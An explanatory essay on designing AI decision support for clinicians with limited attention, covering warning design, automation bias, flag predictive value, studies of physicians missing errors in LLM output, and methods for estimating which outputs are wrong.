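# Designing AI decision support in healthcare for clinicians' limited attention

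## How attention determines whether a warning is noticed

AI decision support in healthcare is software that gives clinicians answers, drafts, summaries, risk scores or alerts, and leaves the decision to them. Current products answer clinical questions, draft notes and patient messages, and suggest diagnoses. Many use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text. LLMs write fluently even when the content is wrong, so a wrong dose, or a citation to a paper that does not contain the claim, looks much like the text around it.

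The usual safeguard against AI errors is the clinician who reads the output. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls the clinician the "final filter" but cautions that people don't always review effectively or consistently. The time a clinician can spend checking outputs in a given period is the attention budget. Designers try to direct that time with warnings. A general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", appears on every output. A flag marks a specific output, or part of one, as possibly wrong and in need of checking.

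A hospital physician, late in a shift, wants to give levofloxacin to a patient with weak kidneys. The kidneys clear this antibiotic, and the patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is 38 ml per minute. She asks an LLM-based product for the dose. The answer has four paragraphs and six citations, and all of it is correct except one sentence, which gives the threshold for reducing the dose as 30 when the drug label it cites gives 50. A small grey mark follows that citation, and hovering over it shows the words "source may not support this claim". She reads the dose, enters the order and goes to her next patient without opening the warning.

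### Four steps between a warning and a catch

For the grey mark to stop the wrong dose, four things have to happen in order. The physician has to see it, in the plain sense that her eyes land on it. She has to attend to it, so that it registers as more than decoration. She has to judge it correctly, which here means opening the label and working out that the sentence is wrong. Then she has to act on that and change the order. Each step depends on the one before, so the chance of a catch is the four chances multiplied together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of physicians in her position see the mark, half of those attend to it, 70% of those judge it correctly and 90% of those change the order:

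0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.25

No step fails more than half the time, yet three errors in four get past the warning. Some physicians will know the right threshold anyway, and the unaided detection rate is the share of errors that users catch when nothing is flagged. The arithmetic also gives a rough idea of where improvement helps most. Making the last step perfect raises the share of errors caught through the warning to only 28%, while raising attention from 50% to 75% raises it to 38%.

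*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) divides a pilot's response to an unexpected event into a very similar chain of noticing, diagnosing and responding. The researchers argue that surprise can slow all three steps, but that the greater danger is not noticing the event at all. They pooled 25 studies in realistic flight simulators, where the events included an aircraft on the runway and a warning light on the panel. On average, the trained pilots in these studies missed 32% of the events, many of which could have killed them in a real cockpit.

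### Looking without noticing

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attention is on something else. In the best-known medical demonstration, from 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of the radiologists did not see it, although eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

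*Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) tested whether physicians notice an out-of-place sentence in a written report. Ninety physicians read four radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and described any abnormalities. One report had a stray line between two sentences about the bones. For 46 physicians, the line came from a normal eye examination and described pupils reacting to light. For the other 44, it came from the television series *Doctor Who*. Three quarters of the physicians given the television line noticed it, but only 21.7% of those given the eye examination line did. The eye examination line matched the vocabulary and rhythm of the text around it, as an LLM's errors usually do.

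People who knew about the experiment readily found the inserted text when the researchers asked them to look for it. Of the 43 physicians who noticed something odd, one wrote that they would contact the radiology department. The stray text was harmless, so there was little reason to call, but noticing a warning does not guarantee that a clinician will act on it.

It is uncertain how far these findings reflect inattentional blindness. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 articles and concluded that most did not clearly show it to be the cause of the errors. Their criteria require that the object be entirely unexpected, that the main task not require finding it, and that experimenters measure noticing directly. Kates and colleagues never directly asked the physicians whether they had seen the odd sentence, so some may have noticed it but written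 nothing, and the true share who noticed may be above 21.7%.

For a product team, the more useful result in that review comes from an older MRI study of 60 patients with known brain lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine read found the lesions in 39 patients (65%). Two other radiologists, told to look for that type of lesion, found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients (93%) on the same scans. The comparison is loose because the readers differed, but the gap is large. A good flag gives the reader the same sort of instruction by showing where to look and what to look for.

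### Long sessions and rare errors

Attention also fades with time. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force found that its radar operators became less efficient over a shift. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes a test of this problem that the psychologist Norman Mackworth built in 1948. People watched a pointer tick around a blank clock face for two hours and responded whenever it made a double jump. Their performance declined after about half an hour. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* summarizes later work, which found that performance usually declines within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of the decline occurring in the first 15 minutes.

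After 75 years, researchers still disagree about what declines during a long watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes three possibilities: watchers may become less able to tell signals from noise, they may become more reluctant to report a signal, or they may stop looking for stretches at a time. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that the line "please review carefully" above an AI draft is unlikely to help. Because Mackworth studied two-hour watches, the finding applies better to someone clearing a long queue of drafted messages or notes than to a physician who asks one question and reads for a minute.

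Improving a decision support product can make its remaining errors harder to catch, because they become rarer and people are bad at finding rare things. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original laboratory demonstration, misses rose from 7% to 30% when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. In decision support, the equivalent of that share is error prevalence, the share of outputs that are wrong before any checking.

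*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. Professional searchers showed no reliable advantage over novices. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed the misses mainly to mind wandering. Readers who have become too reluctant to report errors would need a reason to expect them, while those whose minds have wandered would need an interruption.

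The size of the effect in a clinic is much less certain than its direction. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told participants after every trial whether they had been right, which clinicians reading AI answers are seldom told. Small studies also tended to report the most extreme results, a pattern that can come from selective publication. Almost all of this work concerns searching pictures for objects. These results therefore can't be used to predict a jump from 7% to 30% for AI answers. AHRQ does describe the same hazard in clinical AI as "automation complacency", in which people monitor a system poorly, especially when it is highly reliable.

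### What repetition does to a warning

Habituation means that people respond less to something the more often it recurs. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked it outside the laboratory in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Every download triggered a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. About a third of the warnings included a dangerous permission, such as deleting the user's photos, and the researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one.

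Correct refusals fell from 87% to 55% among students whose warning always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among those whose warning changed its appearance each time. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so refusals can fall even when warnings are few. Responses partly recovered after a day or more without warnings. In a companion experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, attention to the warnings declined over a five-day week even though it partly recovered overnight. Vance and colleagues favor the explanation that the brain stores a model of the warning, compares each new warning with it, and responds less when the two match.

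A general warning on an AI answer is less likely to be noticed than the one in this experiment, because it is identical every time, a heavy user may see it dozens of times a day, and it contains no information about the answer it is attached to. Changing its color or wording would probably slow the decline in attention, but would not give the reader a better reason to look. Hospitals already know a related problem, alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to alerts as the alerts become more numerous, repetitive or uninformative.

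### What draws the eye

Christopher Wickens, the psychologist who led the pilot study, and colleagues have combined several of these influences in a model of where people look. It goes by the initials SEEV, for four properties of a place on a display:

- Salience is how strongly the place stands out from its background.
- Effort is the work of moving attention there from the current spot.
- Expectancy is how likely the viewer thinks it is that something new will appear there.
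- Value is the importance of the task that the place serves, multiplied by how relevant an event there would be to that task.

One model of visual attention predicts where people look by adding four factors with adjustable weights. Salience, expectancy and value draw the eye to a location, and the effort of looking there discourages it. Wickens and colleagues extended the model to predict how often pilots would miss an unexpected event, and its predictions came within 14 percentage points of the pooled simulator results in all six conditions they tried. Expectancy mattered a great deal for events outside the cockpit window, where pilots missed 50% of complete surprises and 23% of events that followed an earlier failure in the same session. Differences between the displays used in the two sets of studies may explain part of that gap, and for events on the instrument panel there was no gap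 (41% in both cases). With a compelling display, a three-dimensional "highway in the sky" that guided the flight path, pilots missed 55% of surprising outside events, against 33% without it. A complete, well-written AI answer may hold a reader's attention in a similar way, but this is an analogy, and nobody has shown it with these data.

All four terms of the model make the physician less likely to click the citation link in the levofloxacin answer. Its salience is low because it is a small number that looks like the five other small numbers. The effort is high because a click opens another page, often a long document, in which she must find the one relevant line. Expectancy is low if the last twenty citations she opened were fine. The value is indirect because her task is to order a drug, and the link matters to that task only if the answer is wrong.

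In two studies of general-purpose products, people seldom clicked on the sources cited. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) tested several AI chat systems and reports that rates of hovering over and clicking on references were below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the most engagement, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were mostly well satisfied with answers they had not verified. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) examined the summaries that Google places above its search results and reports that 1% of visits to pages with such a summary led to a click on a source it cited. Clinicians may well check more when they have a patient in mind, but a design that assumes they routinely check links needs evidence that they do.

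A flag can change all four terms. Color raises salience. Printing the relevant source passage beside the claim reduces effort. If flags are rare and usually right, readers learn to expect a real problem when they see one. A few words on what is at stake (here, an overdose) raise the value. Teams tend to start with color because it is easy to add. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens note in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that guidance on visual warnings stresses salience, but they caution that salience alone does not guarantee that people will notice an alert, because the task and the surrounding display also matter.

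### Attention as the scarce resource

Flags use up attention as well as directing it. Herbert Simon made the general argument in a 1971 essay, where he wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In passages reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he adds that most of the burden of information falls on the person who receives it, and that a new information system reduces the demand on other people's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out.

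The levofloxacin answer does badly by that test if the physician is meant to verify it herself. If each source takes two minutes to check, an invented but modest figure, six citations take her twelve minutes, which could easily be longer than looking up the dose in the label. A verifier, a program that checks an output against a source, could check all six and flag the one that fails, leaving her with two minutes of work. If it marked five of the six as doubtful, it would save her very little time.

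### Automation bias and the counts behind a flag

A physician may see and read the mark but still decide that the product is probably right. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny, and trials have measured it in physicians. AHRQ notes that it is strongest under time pressure and heavy workload, the conditions that lead hospitals to buy such tools. Flags can also contribute to this bias. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance based partly on interviews, warns that people under pressure may come to treat the absence of an AI flag as a sign of low risk.

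Whether a reader should trust a flag, or the absence of one, depends on the detector that places the flags. Three measures describe a detector, and a table of invented counts can define them. Suppose a product generates 1,000 cited claims and 50 of them are wrong, so the error prevalence is 5%.

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
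| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of correct outputs that it leaves unflagged (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong (40 of 135, or about 30%). Even with fairly high sensitivity and specificity, about seven in ten flags send the clinician to check a correct output.

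Readers notice how often a flagged claim turns out to be wrong, which is the detector's positive predictive value (PPV). PPV falls as errors become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. If the product improves until only 10 claims in 1,000 are wrong, a detector that catches 80% of wrong claims and flags 10% of correct ones will flag 8 wrong claims and 99 correct ones, and its PPV will drop to about 7%. Readers who keep finding nothing wrong with flagged claims have good reason to stop opening the flags.

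A detector's sensitivity is also only an upper limit on the share of wrong claims that its flags can help correct. In the table, 40 of the 50 wrong claims are flagged. If clinicians see, attend to, judge and act on a quarter of those flags, as in the four-step illustration, they correct about 10 claims, so a detector with 80% sensitivity produces a catch rate of 20%.

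## Measuring how much clinicians check and how much they catch

Flags are worth adding only if they lead clinicians to catch errors they would otherwise have missed. Before designing anything, a product team therefore needs to know what share of errors clinicians catch without flags, and roughly how much time they have for checking. Researchers have measured detection in several experiments, with discouraging results. Checking time is harder to observe, but figures on how often clinicians use one popular product allow a rough estimate.

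### Errors left in drafted messages

Patients often write to their doctors through online portals, and more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help answer them, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. An LLM drafts the reply, and a clinician edits and sends it. In 2025 Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well the clinician's part works. They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply, and asked them to edit the replies. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

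- a misspelled medication name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

The physicians, working unaided, missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to the summary of the paper in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four.

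Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each erroneous draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in, which is four or more physicians in a group of 20. A team that treats edits as proof of review would count all of them as having checked the draft.

Surveys would mislead the team too. After the task, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. The physicians could not know what they had missed, so their answers measure only how trustworthy and safe the drafts seemed.

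The one-third figure is imprecise. If 7 of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 15% to 59%. Four errors are also a small sample of what can go wrong in a message, where problems can be as different as a misspelled drug name and a missed emergency.

It is also unclear whether physicians would catch more or fewer errors at work than in the test. Four of the 18 drafts in the test were wrong. If errors are rarer in a real inbox, the low-prevalence effect should make them harder to catch. Medical Economics quotes Biro and colleagues' suggestion that, even in their short test, a run of mostly sound drafts had lowered the physicians' vigilance. But physicians may take more care with a patient they know than with an invented one.

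### Junior clinicians and hallucinated facts

A hallucination is false content that an LLM generates as if it were fact. In September 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a test of whether junior clinicians could spot hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The clinicians caught 15.8% of the hallucinations, according to *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's newsletter (Ashoo, 2026). Thirteen percent of the clinicians caught none.

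These clinicians were no better at detecting errors when the clinical stakes were higher. Either they did not focus their checking on the parts of an answer that could hurt someone, or doing so did not help them catch more of the serious errors. A team therefore cannot assume that its users will find the most dangerous errors unprompted.

Ashoo cautions that results from junior clinicians in simulated encounters do not carry over to experienced physicians. Experience does seem to help, though perhaps less than senior doctors think. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings, which they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen these ratings themselves and made 12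 of the last 40 wrong.

| Experience of the reader | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When a suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers resisted it more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Clinicians get to know a product that is usually right in the same way.

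The difference between 15.8% and one third probably does not mean much. The two studies used different errors, different tasks and clinicians at different stages of their careers. Either figure does show how little a design gains from review alone. The share of outputs that are still wrong after review is the error prevalence multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss. Take the invented prevalence of 5% from the earlier table of counts:

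- If clinicians catch one third of errors, 0.05 × 0.67 ≈ 3.3% of outputs remain wrong.
- If they catch 15.8%, 0.05 × 0.842 ≈ 4.2% remain wrong.

A team could halve the first of those figures by halving the number of errors the product makes or by doubling the detection rate to two thirds. If it cannot halve the errors, it has to try to double the detection rate with a flagging system.

Anyone repeating these tests should also count how often clinicians "correct" text that was right, because a clinician who marked every sentence as wrong would have a detection rate of 100% without being useful.

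### Wrong advice in a diagnostic trial

Clinicians need to catch errors in order to make good decisions, and some experiments measure those decisions directly. Qazi and colleagues did so in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and could choose whether to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o.

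Half the physicians received six error-free recommendations, while the other half received three error-free ones and three to which the researchers had deliberately added errors. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received partly wrong advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The gap was wider for the leading diagnosis alone. The first group got it right in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of about 18 points.

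These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. Three of the six cases came with sound advice in both groups. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the whole loss fell on the other three, at about 28 points per case. Only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If the errors affected only those physicians, they lost about 40 points on each flawed case (28 ÷ 0.7). The trial tested neither assumption, so the 40-point figure is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

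Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have this effect. A mislabeled blood test or a confident, mistaken colleague would presumably lower a physician's score too. If they are right, the trial is weak evidence for a bias specific to automation, and teaching physicians to be equally skeptical of everything an AI produces is the wrong remedy.

The design leaves the first part of that objection open. Qazi and colleagues assigned physicians to groups at random, so they can attribute the gap to the errors in the advice. To attribute it to the advice coming from a machine, they would have needed another group that received the same wrong diagnoses from a human source. They also had no group working without advice, so the 14 points may combine harm from bad recommendations with the loss of help from good ones, in unknown proportions.

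In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomized 111 medical students and included a control group who saw no AI explanation. Misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the control group, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. Practicing physicians may be harder to mislead than these novices and better able to use good advice.

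The trial shows that physicians trained in AI literacy can still be misled by AI. It doesn't support Ashoo's conclusion that the training made no difference to automation bias, because all 44 physicians had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

The most awkward gap for designers is that a final score does not show where the physician went wrong. A physician who copied the recommendation without a second look gets the same low score as one who read it closely, compared it with a reference and found it convincing, although the first needs an interruption and the second needs better evidence. A team running its own version could record which references physicians open and ask them afterwards why they accepted or rejected the advice.

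Whether the effect is specific to AI matters less to a product team than to a psychologist, because the team is responsible for the wrong information either way. The second part of the objection matters a good deal. Suppose that 5 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, and that a newly skeptical physician rejects 20 of them without knowing which are wrong. On average, she will reject one wrong recommendation and 19 right ones. Skepticism helps only when it falls mainly on the wrong outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial, with 72 physicians, of one way to direct it there.

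### How often clinicians ask, and when they check

The best figures on everyday use are for OpenEvidence, which uses an LLM to answer medical questions and attaches references to its answers. Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues analyzed its US records from January 2024 to June 2026 and published the results in *JAMA* in October 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that they counted 271 million queries from 952,008 clinicians. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over the period, and average monthly queries per active user rose from 18 to 39.5, or about two per working day.

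The least experienced clinicians, those with fewer than 10 years in practice, submitted the most queries, at 43.4 a month, compared with 29.9 for those with 20 years or more. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants averaged 44.5 and physicians 37.1, according to the news site Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026).

Many of the questions fell outside the user's own specialty, from 35% for oncologists and hematologists to about 70% for surgeons and 88% for emergency physicians. The researchers used an LLM to sort the queries by topic and purpose, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The emergency figure may partly reflect how they drew the boundaries between specialties, because almost everything an emergency physician treats also belongs to another specialty. Still, a surgeon asking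 about a heart drug has less knowledge to check the answer against than a cardiologist does.

Physicians also mostly asked different kinds of questions from those the trials examined. Of their questions, 33.1% were about treatment and management and 13.9% were about diagnosis. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a post on a French-language blog about medical AI, points out that most published evaluations test diagnosis or exam questions, so the reliability of these products on treatments and doses is largely unknown. The trial by Qazi and colleagues concerned diagnosis, whereas the physician with the levofloxacin question was asking about a dose.

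Three of the *JAMA* authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data but did not fund the study. These ties are a reason for more caution about any favorable interpretation than about simple counts of queries. The counts do not show how accurate the answers were or how often anyone checked them.

There is little evidence on how often clinicians check AI answers. NBC News asked doctors in 2026 how often they open the sources that OpenEvidence cites, and most said they do so only when a result is unexpected, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. These were journalists' interviews, not a survey, and people may misremember their habits. But the doctors' answer fits the low click rates in the studies of general-purpose products, and checking only unexpected results is a sensible way to save time.

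Checking only surprising answers has a serious weakness, however, because surprise depends on what the reader already knows. A nephrologist who sees a levofloxacin threshold of 30 may remember that the label gives 50, and will open the source to see which number is right. The hospital physician has no firm number in mind, so 30 looks reasonable to her and she does not check. The habit therefore works best for errors the clinician might have caught without the source, and worst for questions outside her field, where she most needs the product.

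Clinicians also check correct answers that surprise them. Medical advice changes, and an accurate summary of a new guideline will surprise anyone who learned the old one. Checking is worthwhile then because the clinician learns something, but it takes time without finding an error. A product team could look for this pattern in its logs by comparing how often users open sources for questions inside and outside their specialty. If they open fewer outside it, users are checking less on topics they know less about.

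### Estimating the attention budget

A clinician who wanted to verify every citation would need far more time than any clinic allows. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, put 150 standardized prompts to OpenEvidence and received 4,979 citations, or about 33 per answer. They were studying the references themselves and not the burden on readers, but the count allows a simple calculation for an average user:

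33.2 citations × 39.5 queries ≈ 1,310 citations a month

Checking them all would take about 22 hours a month, or nearly three working days, assuming one minute each. The average nurse practitioner or physician assistant, with 44.5 queries, would need almost 25 hours.

One minute is an optimistic estimate for verification, which Ashoo divides into three jobs. The reader first confirms that the source exists and contains the claim, then judges whether the AI has interpreted it correctly, including the study's limitations and the patients it excluded. Finally, the reader decides whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient. A minute might be enough for the first job if the product links to the exact passage. The second requires reading a good part of the study. The third is close to answering the original question from scratch, and Ashoo reasonably asks what the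 clinician has gained by using an AI.

The estimate is too high in other respects. Standardized test prompts may produce longer answers than the questions clinicians type between patients. Clinicians also don't need to verify everything in an answer. For the levofloxacin order, only the sentence about the dose matters. If three citations per answer bear on the decision, the monthly total falls from 1,310 to about 120. Checking those would take two hours at a minute each, which might be feasible as long as clinicians can tell which three citations matter.

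The next step is to compare the work with the time available. Suppose a clinician can spare five minutes per working day to check citations, or 100 minutes over a 20-day month. The five minutes is an invented figure, which a team should replace with one from its own users.

| Time to check one citation | Time to check all 1,310 | Citations checked in 100 minutes | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|---|
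| 1 minute | 22 hours | 100 | 7.6% |
| 2 minutes | 44 hours | 50 | 3.8% |
| 5 minutes | 109 hours | 20 | 1.5% |

Even in the first row, the clinician can check only about one citation in thirteen. If she picks them at random, she will open only about one in thirteen of the wrong ones, however good she is at judging sources. She will catch more if something directs her to the doubtful citations, and more still if each check takes less time. Cutting a check from two minutes to one, for example by showing the relevant passage beside the claim, doubles the number she can do in the same total time.

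Product logs can replace some of these assumptions. A team can record how long users spend on an answer, how often they open a source and how long they keep it open. The time users now spend on sources is a fair first estimate of the attention budget, because they have already shown they will spend it. This estimate could be too low, because the logs won't show when some clinicians check by calling a pharmacist or opening a reference in another window. It could also be too high, because clinicians may leave a source open without reading it. Watching a few clinicians at work would help a team judge which error is larger.

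The attention clinicians have for checking varies widely, so an average can mislead. Someone who asks two questions in a quiet office can check each answer more carefully than someone who asks ten during a night shift, and a clinician who has enough attention for checking on an average day may have none left on a busy one.

### The work of editing drafts

When clinicians work from drafted messages, editing takes time they could spend checking. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing such drafts require in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* The Dartmouth researchers started with 146,000 exchanges between primary care patients and clinicians at a large US health system. For their main tests, they had clinicians write good replies to several hundred messages, had LLMs draft replies to the same messages, and compared the two.

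A second model takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. The clinician would have to add anything the draft lacks and delete any part of the draft that goes unmatched. The researchers combined these additions and deletions into a single score, which they interpret as the expected reduction in editing compared with writing the reply from scratch. The matching model agreed with expert annotators 96% of the time.

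The best commercial model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing the themes of a good reply, scored 0.26. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to write, but the clinician would have kept only 20% of each draft. By this measure, the clinician saves about a quarter of the editing, and most of the remaining work is reading and removing unneeded text. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and may well write better drafts.

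However, a better model may help less than expected. For 40 of the messages, the researchers collected replies from three clinicians and scored one clinician's reply as if it were a draft for another. These replies scored 0.24 on average, slightly below the best AI. Clinicians evidently disagree about what to put in a message, so a draft can be sound and still need extensive editing. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that drafts would have to adapt to the individual clinician.

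Edits are a poor measure of how much clinicians check. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians edited drafts but left serious errors in them. The Dartmouth comparison suggests that clinicians would also rewrite a lot of text that has nothing wrong with it. A high edit rate may mean that clinicians are reading carefully, or only that they dislike the style. To measure how many errors clinicians catch, a team has to know which errors were in the drafts and check whether they remain in the messages sent.

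The Dartmouth score measures overlap in content, not time, and it counts an addition and a deletion as equal work. Deleting a sentence takes a second, but the clinician first has to read it and decide that it can go. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warns that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the message themselves, but the team has not yet studied actual editing time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks that a draft needing changes to 75% of its content may take more effort than it saves, and guesses that the figure has to fall below 30% before the benefit is substantial. The best models in the study reduced editing by about a quarter, which puts them much closer to 75% than to 30%.

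*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that, in real-world pilots, few clinicians adopted the drafts and those who did almost always had to edit them. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. In Biro's simulation, by contrast, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Clinicians at work can ignore a draft and write their own reply, so they may use only the drafts that already look right to them. If so, they would reject clumsy drafts but not fluent ones that contain a wrong fact.

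Even a draft that nobody uses can take up attention. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzes the records of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system. They used the drafts at a rate of only 19.4%, although rewriting the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. The system drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80% that never received one. Skipping the drafts for those messages would have saved clinicians some time without requiring any flags.

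## Estimating which outputs are likely to be wrong

A clinician who has time to check only 50 citations a month needs help choosing them, and the product can help only if it estimates how likely each output, or each part of one, is to be wrong. Teams compute such scores from the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it assigned to its words, the agreement between repeated answers, the model's internal states, or a comparison with a source. Only the comparison with a source uses outside evidence about the specific claim. All of these scores cover only the text that is present, so they don't reveal what an answer leaves out.

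Most studies of these signals report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a signal gives a randomly chosen error a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct output. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The easiest signal to get is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 1,373 medical exam questions. The model gave its chosen answers an average probability of 97.3%, but only 82.7% of them were right. It gave 180 of its 237 wrong answers a probability of 90% or higher. Flagging every answer below 90% would have been fairly precise, since about 57 of the 93 flagged answers were wrong, but it would have missed three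 quarters of the errors.

The correct response to 162 of the questions was "I don't know or cannot answer", and GPT-6 Sol chose it for 8.6% of them. Waiting for better models may not solve the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 200 multiple-choice questions, found that larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but that newer models did not always state their confidence more accurately.

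An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If these token probabilities are spread over many candidates, or the chosen token has a low probability, the model is in some sense uncertain at that point.

Much of that uncertainty is about wording. "Reduce the dose below 50" and "patients under 50 need less" mean the same thing, but the probability is split between them. A correct but unpredictable word can look more doubtful than a wrong number. Some commercial models also don't reliably return these probabilities. When Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho requested them from GPT-6 Sol, they received incomplete data.

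### Agreement across repeated answers

Semantic entropy avoids the wording problem by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put the same question to a model ten times, with some randomness in each answer. A second program then grouped the answers by meaning, placing two together if each implied the other. The entropy of the groups is

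H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose the levofloxacin question goes to a model ten times, and five answers put the threshold for reducing the dose at 50, three at 30 and two at 20. Then H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03. If all ten answers agreed, H would be zero.

The paper's medical example was a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. A model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a neighboring one. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the words alone.

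Those answers were about a sentence long. For a longer text, the method has to split the answer into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to the model several times. Grouping by meaning can go wrong. In one case, the program treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as conflicting and rated a correct date as doubtful. Answers can also vary too little. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions may give nearly identical answers even when they are uncertain.

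### When the model repeats the same error

If all ten answers give the levofloxacin threshold as 30, the entropy is zero, which wrongly indicates that the dose is safe. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with such errors, which can arise when a model learns a mistake from its training data. Models have many opportunities to learn such mistakes in medicine. For example, a model trained on ten years of papers citing an old threshold and a few months of papers citing the new one may well give the old threshold every time.

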